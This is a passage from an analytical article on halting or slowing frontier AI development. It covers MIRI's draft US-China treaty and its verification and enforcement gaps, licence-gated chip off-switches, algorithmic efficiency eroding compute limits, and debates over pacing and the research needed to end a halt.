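| Enforcement | Built-in caps and licences, seizure of chips, fines | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| Duration | Temporary | Until development can proceed safely, potentially decades |

MIRI's treaty would ban training runs of a size that companies have already completed, such as the run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. For runs between the two limits, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing before training began. Within 120 days, each country would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.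 A group hiding that many could do little with them, because they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of operators' declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, which still let a model run but make training impractical with 2025 methods. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, even if a hospital depended on them. A licence requirement also leads to a stop when there is doubt.

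The draft agreement has a gap in its rules for inspecting suspected secret sites, where mistrust is greatest. A country that suspects such a site can request a surprise inspection, but the agreement's Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site. The other would still have satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but inspectors might never enter the site.

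Enforcement is also doubtful. The parties would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike on an illegal AI project as an act of aggression, but a nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that agreement if a rival bombed its data centres.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving its problems over several years, and experts would need to agree that the methods work. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. These conditions are better than none, but they leave a lot to judgement.

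The halt would continue by default, because either country could refuse to raise the limits. That guards against a rushed restart, but it also gives a country that is behind in AI, or that wants something else from the other country, a reason to hold out for concessions. An overseer with a veto and plenty of time can do the same.

### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

An order to switch off can't reach a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gets round this by designing a chip that works only while it keeps receiving permission. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each of which does the following:

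1. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
2. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops doing some essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data.

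The allowance starts at zero each time the chip is switched on, and an old licence won't work because it was issued for a different random number. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

If the authority doesn't issue new licences, the chips stop working. Several governments could share control by requiring every government's signature on each licence, so a disagreement would also stop the chips. But if the authority lost its keys, every chip would be disabled permanently, and a thief who copied them could license any chip. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups and dividing control of the keys.

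Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't immediately shut down legitimate users. But 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft allows for a whole training run, in under three hours. A one-day licence would let them perform more than eight times that many. The authority could give large clusters shorter licences, but an outage would then shut those clusters down first.

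A licence of this kind also can't allow people to run a chatbot while preventing them from training a model. Petrie hopes that later versions could permit only particular models or tasks. Until then, the authority would need inspectors to check how people were using the chips.

This is still only a design. Leading chipmakers would have to adopt it, new chips take years to design and manufacture, and the old ones would stay in use for years after that. Outsiders would also have to check the design, the factory and the handling of the keys before rival states could trust the chips. A quicker version might work on existing chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that an update to firmware, the software built into a chip, could add licensing within a year if the chip already had certain security features, as the H100 appears to. But well-equipped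 attackers might defeat the licensing, and owners could decline to install the update.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run that takes *C* operations now will take

*C* / *r*ᵗ

operations after *t* years. For a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today, this gives:

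| Years from now | Threefold improvement each year | Sixfold improvement each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would stop blocking the run after about 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 at the faster. The number of chips that people can safely keep outside monitored facilities also shrinks. After three years of threefold annual improvement, sixteen H100s could do work that takes 432 today, so the agreement would have to cut the allowance from sixteen chips to less than one to stay as strict as it was at the start.

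These rates are very uncertain. The threefold figure is a historical average that Scher and colleagues take from earlier research, and progress is uneven. That research found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The sixfold rate is a test of how much the answer depends on the assumption, and one invention as large as the transformer would exceed it for a year. A halt would also change the rate, since researchers with fewer chips for experiments would probably make slower progress, though AI systems that can do research themselves might speed it up.

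Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit whenever a new model matched an earlier standard with less computing power. That seems sensible, but each reduction would come late, because somebody has to train the more efficient model before the panel can react. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It puts the number of researchers at the top companies at about 5,000, few enough for governments to keep in touch with. But a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI, and they would be very hard to find.

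### Copied weights and countries that stay out

A general halt can't recall weights that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each, and had published the weights of many of them. MIRI's draft would let people keep running these models and ban only retraining that uses more than 10²³ operations. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so if a published model turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to monitor far more computers than the draft covers. Developers may publish more such models while governments are still deciding whether to act, which is a good reason to build the off switch early.

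The draft would deny AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries that don't join, and would let members keep using chips under supervision, which gives countries a reason to sign. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons works in a broadly similar way, and historians generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built its own. The world has survived those failures so far, but a treaty meant to ensure that nobody ever builds superintelligence would fail completely if even one country built it.

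Smuggling makes this harder, since MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A member that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, which a government planning to race ahead would hardly do voluntarily. The draft mentions a stronger alternative, in which the United States and China each install a switch that can permanently disable the other's clusters. This would give each country a good reason to stay in the treaty, but also to fear the other in any unrelated crisis.

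### The cases for and against a general halt

The argument for a halt starts from how bad the worst outcome would be. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no other industry is allowed to run a risk anywhere near that high. Since nobody knows which training run would be the dangerous one, they would stop well before reaching it. An unnecessary halt would delay new medicines and other benefits, and people who die in the meantime would never get them. But humanity could restart development after a halt, whereas it couldn't recover from extinction. The strength of this argument depends on whether the 10 per cent is roughly right and whether a halt would reduce it.

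Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, doubts that such a halt could work. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that each country would have to slow down without being able to confirm that its rivals had. He says inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a uranium centrifuge. He also notes that within a year of the United States restricting exports of advanced chips, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. He prefers measures that help each country whatever the others do, such as keeping people in charge of lethal decisions and opening crisis lines between governments.

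Amir is right that the trust is missing, but inspectors can enforce a limit on training by counting chips and checking what the chips are doing, without understanding the model. Large data centres are at least as visible as centrifuges. But his objection gets stronger every year as algorithms improve and chips spread.

The halt would also require extensive surveillance of researchers as well as machines. Scher and colleagues reply that continuing AI development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That argument works only for people who already think superintelligence is likely soon. Anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance in return for a speculative benefit.

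A halt could also end badly. Since MIRI's draft leaves the chips in place, a country that broke out of the agreement could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips would give others a decade or more to respond, but people would lose the AI services they already use. On balance, the ability to halt is much easier to defend than an immediate halt lasting decades, because it lets governments wait for more evidence before deciding, though it helps only if they recognise when to use it.

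### Slower pacing and talks between the United States and China

Some people in the AI industry want to slow development without stopping it. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

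Slower progress gives people more time to test each model and fix its faults before the next one arrives. Unlike a long halt, it also lets them keep learning from newer systems, and it requires much less of governments. Evaluators inside the companies could have the access that an outside regulator would have lacked during OpenAI's pauses.

But slowing development may only postpone the danger, because a limit on pace doesn't set a point at which a developer has to stop. An evaluator who finds a serious fault can report it, but can't block the next training run unless somebody gives her that power. A limit on pace may also be harder to verify than a ban. If inspectors find a huge training run under a ban, they know somebody has broken the rule, but under a limit on pace they have to judge whether the run advances AI faster than the limit allows.

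Any of these plans would eventually need the United States and China to take part. After a summit between their presidents, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported. MIRI's staged plan puts secure communication channels at its second stage, before any limits on training, so this is real but early progress. Governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres before they can discuss an accident.

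### Who does the work that would end a halt

Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their proposal. A halt provides time that people must then use. Every condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending a halt requires people to produce something, such as working alignment methods or a well-run international project.

MIRI's draft assigns only part of that job. Its articles require the technical body to develop better ways of verifying how people use chips, and allow exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations. None of the fifteen articles requires anyone to fund or carry out alignment research. An appendix describes that research as a later stage, in which the world turns its efforts to the problem.

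Developers might do the research anyway to get the halt lifted, just as OpenAI repaired its systems to resume training. But OpenAI expected to restart within weeks. A company facing a twenty-year halt might move its staff to other products, and a government behind in AI might be happy for the halt to continue. The halt could also hinder the research. Scientists could still study existing models, but not the more capable ones they were worried about, and a discovery about how models work might also show how to train them more cheaply, which the treaty restricts.

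If nobody does safety research during the halt, it may drag on because the conditions for ending it are never met, depriving people of any benefits safe AI could have brought. Or it may collapse, and developers will start again with the same safety problems and perhaps better algorithms. The extra years would still be worth something to the people who lived through them, but the danger would be no smaller afterward. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring each member to contribute money and monitored chips to safety research from the first day, in proportion to the chips it declared. The members would then have to decide which research to support, which they couldn't do with only a veto.
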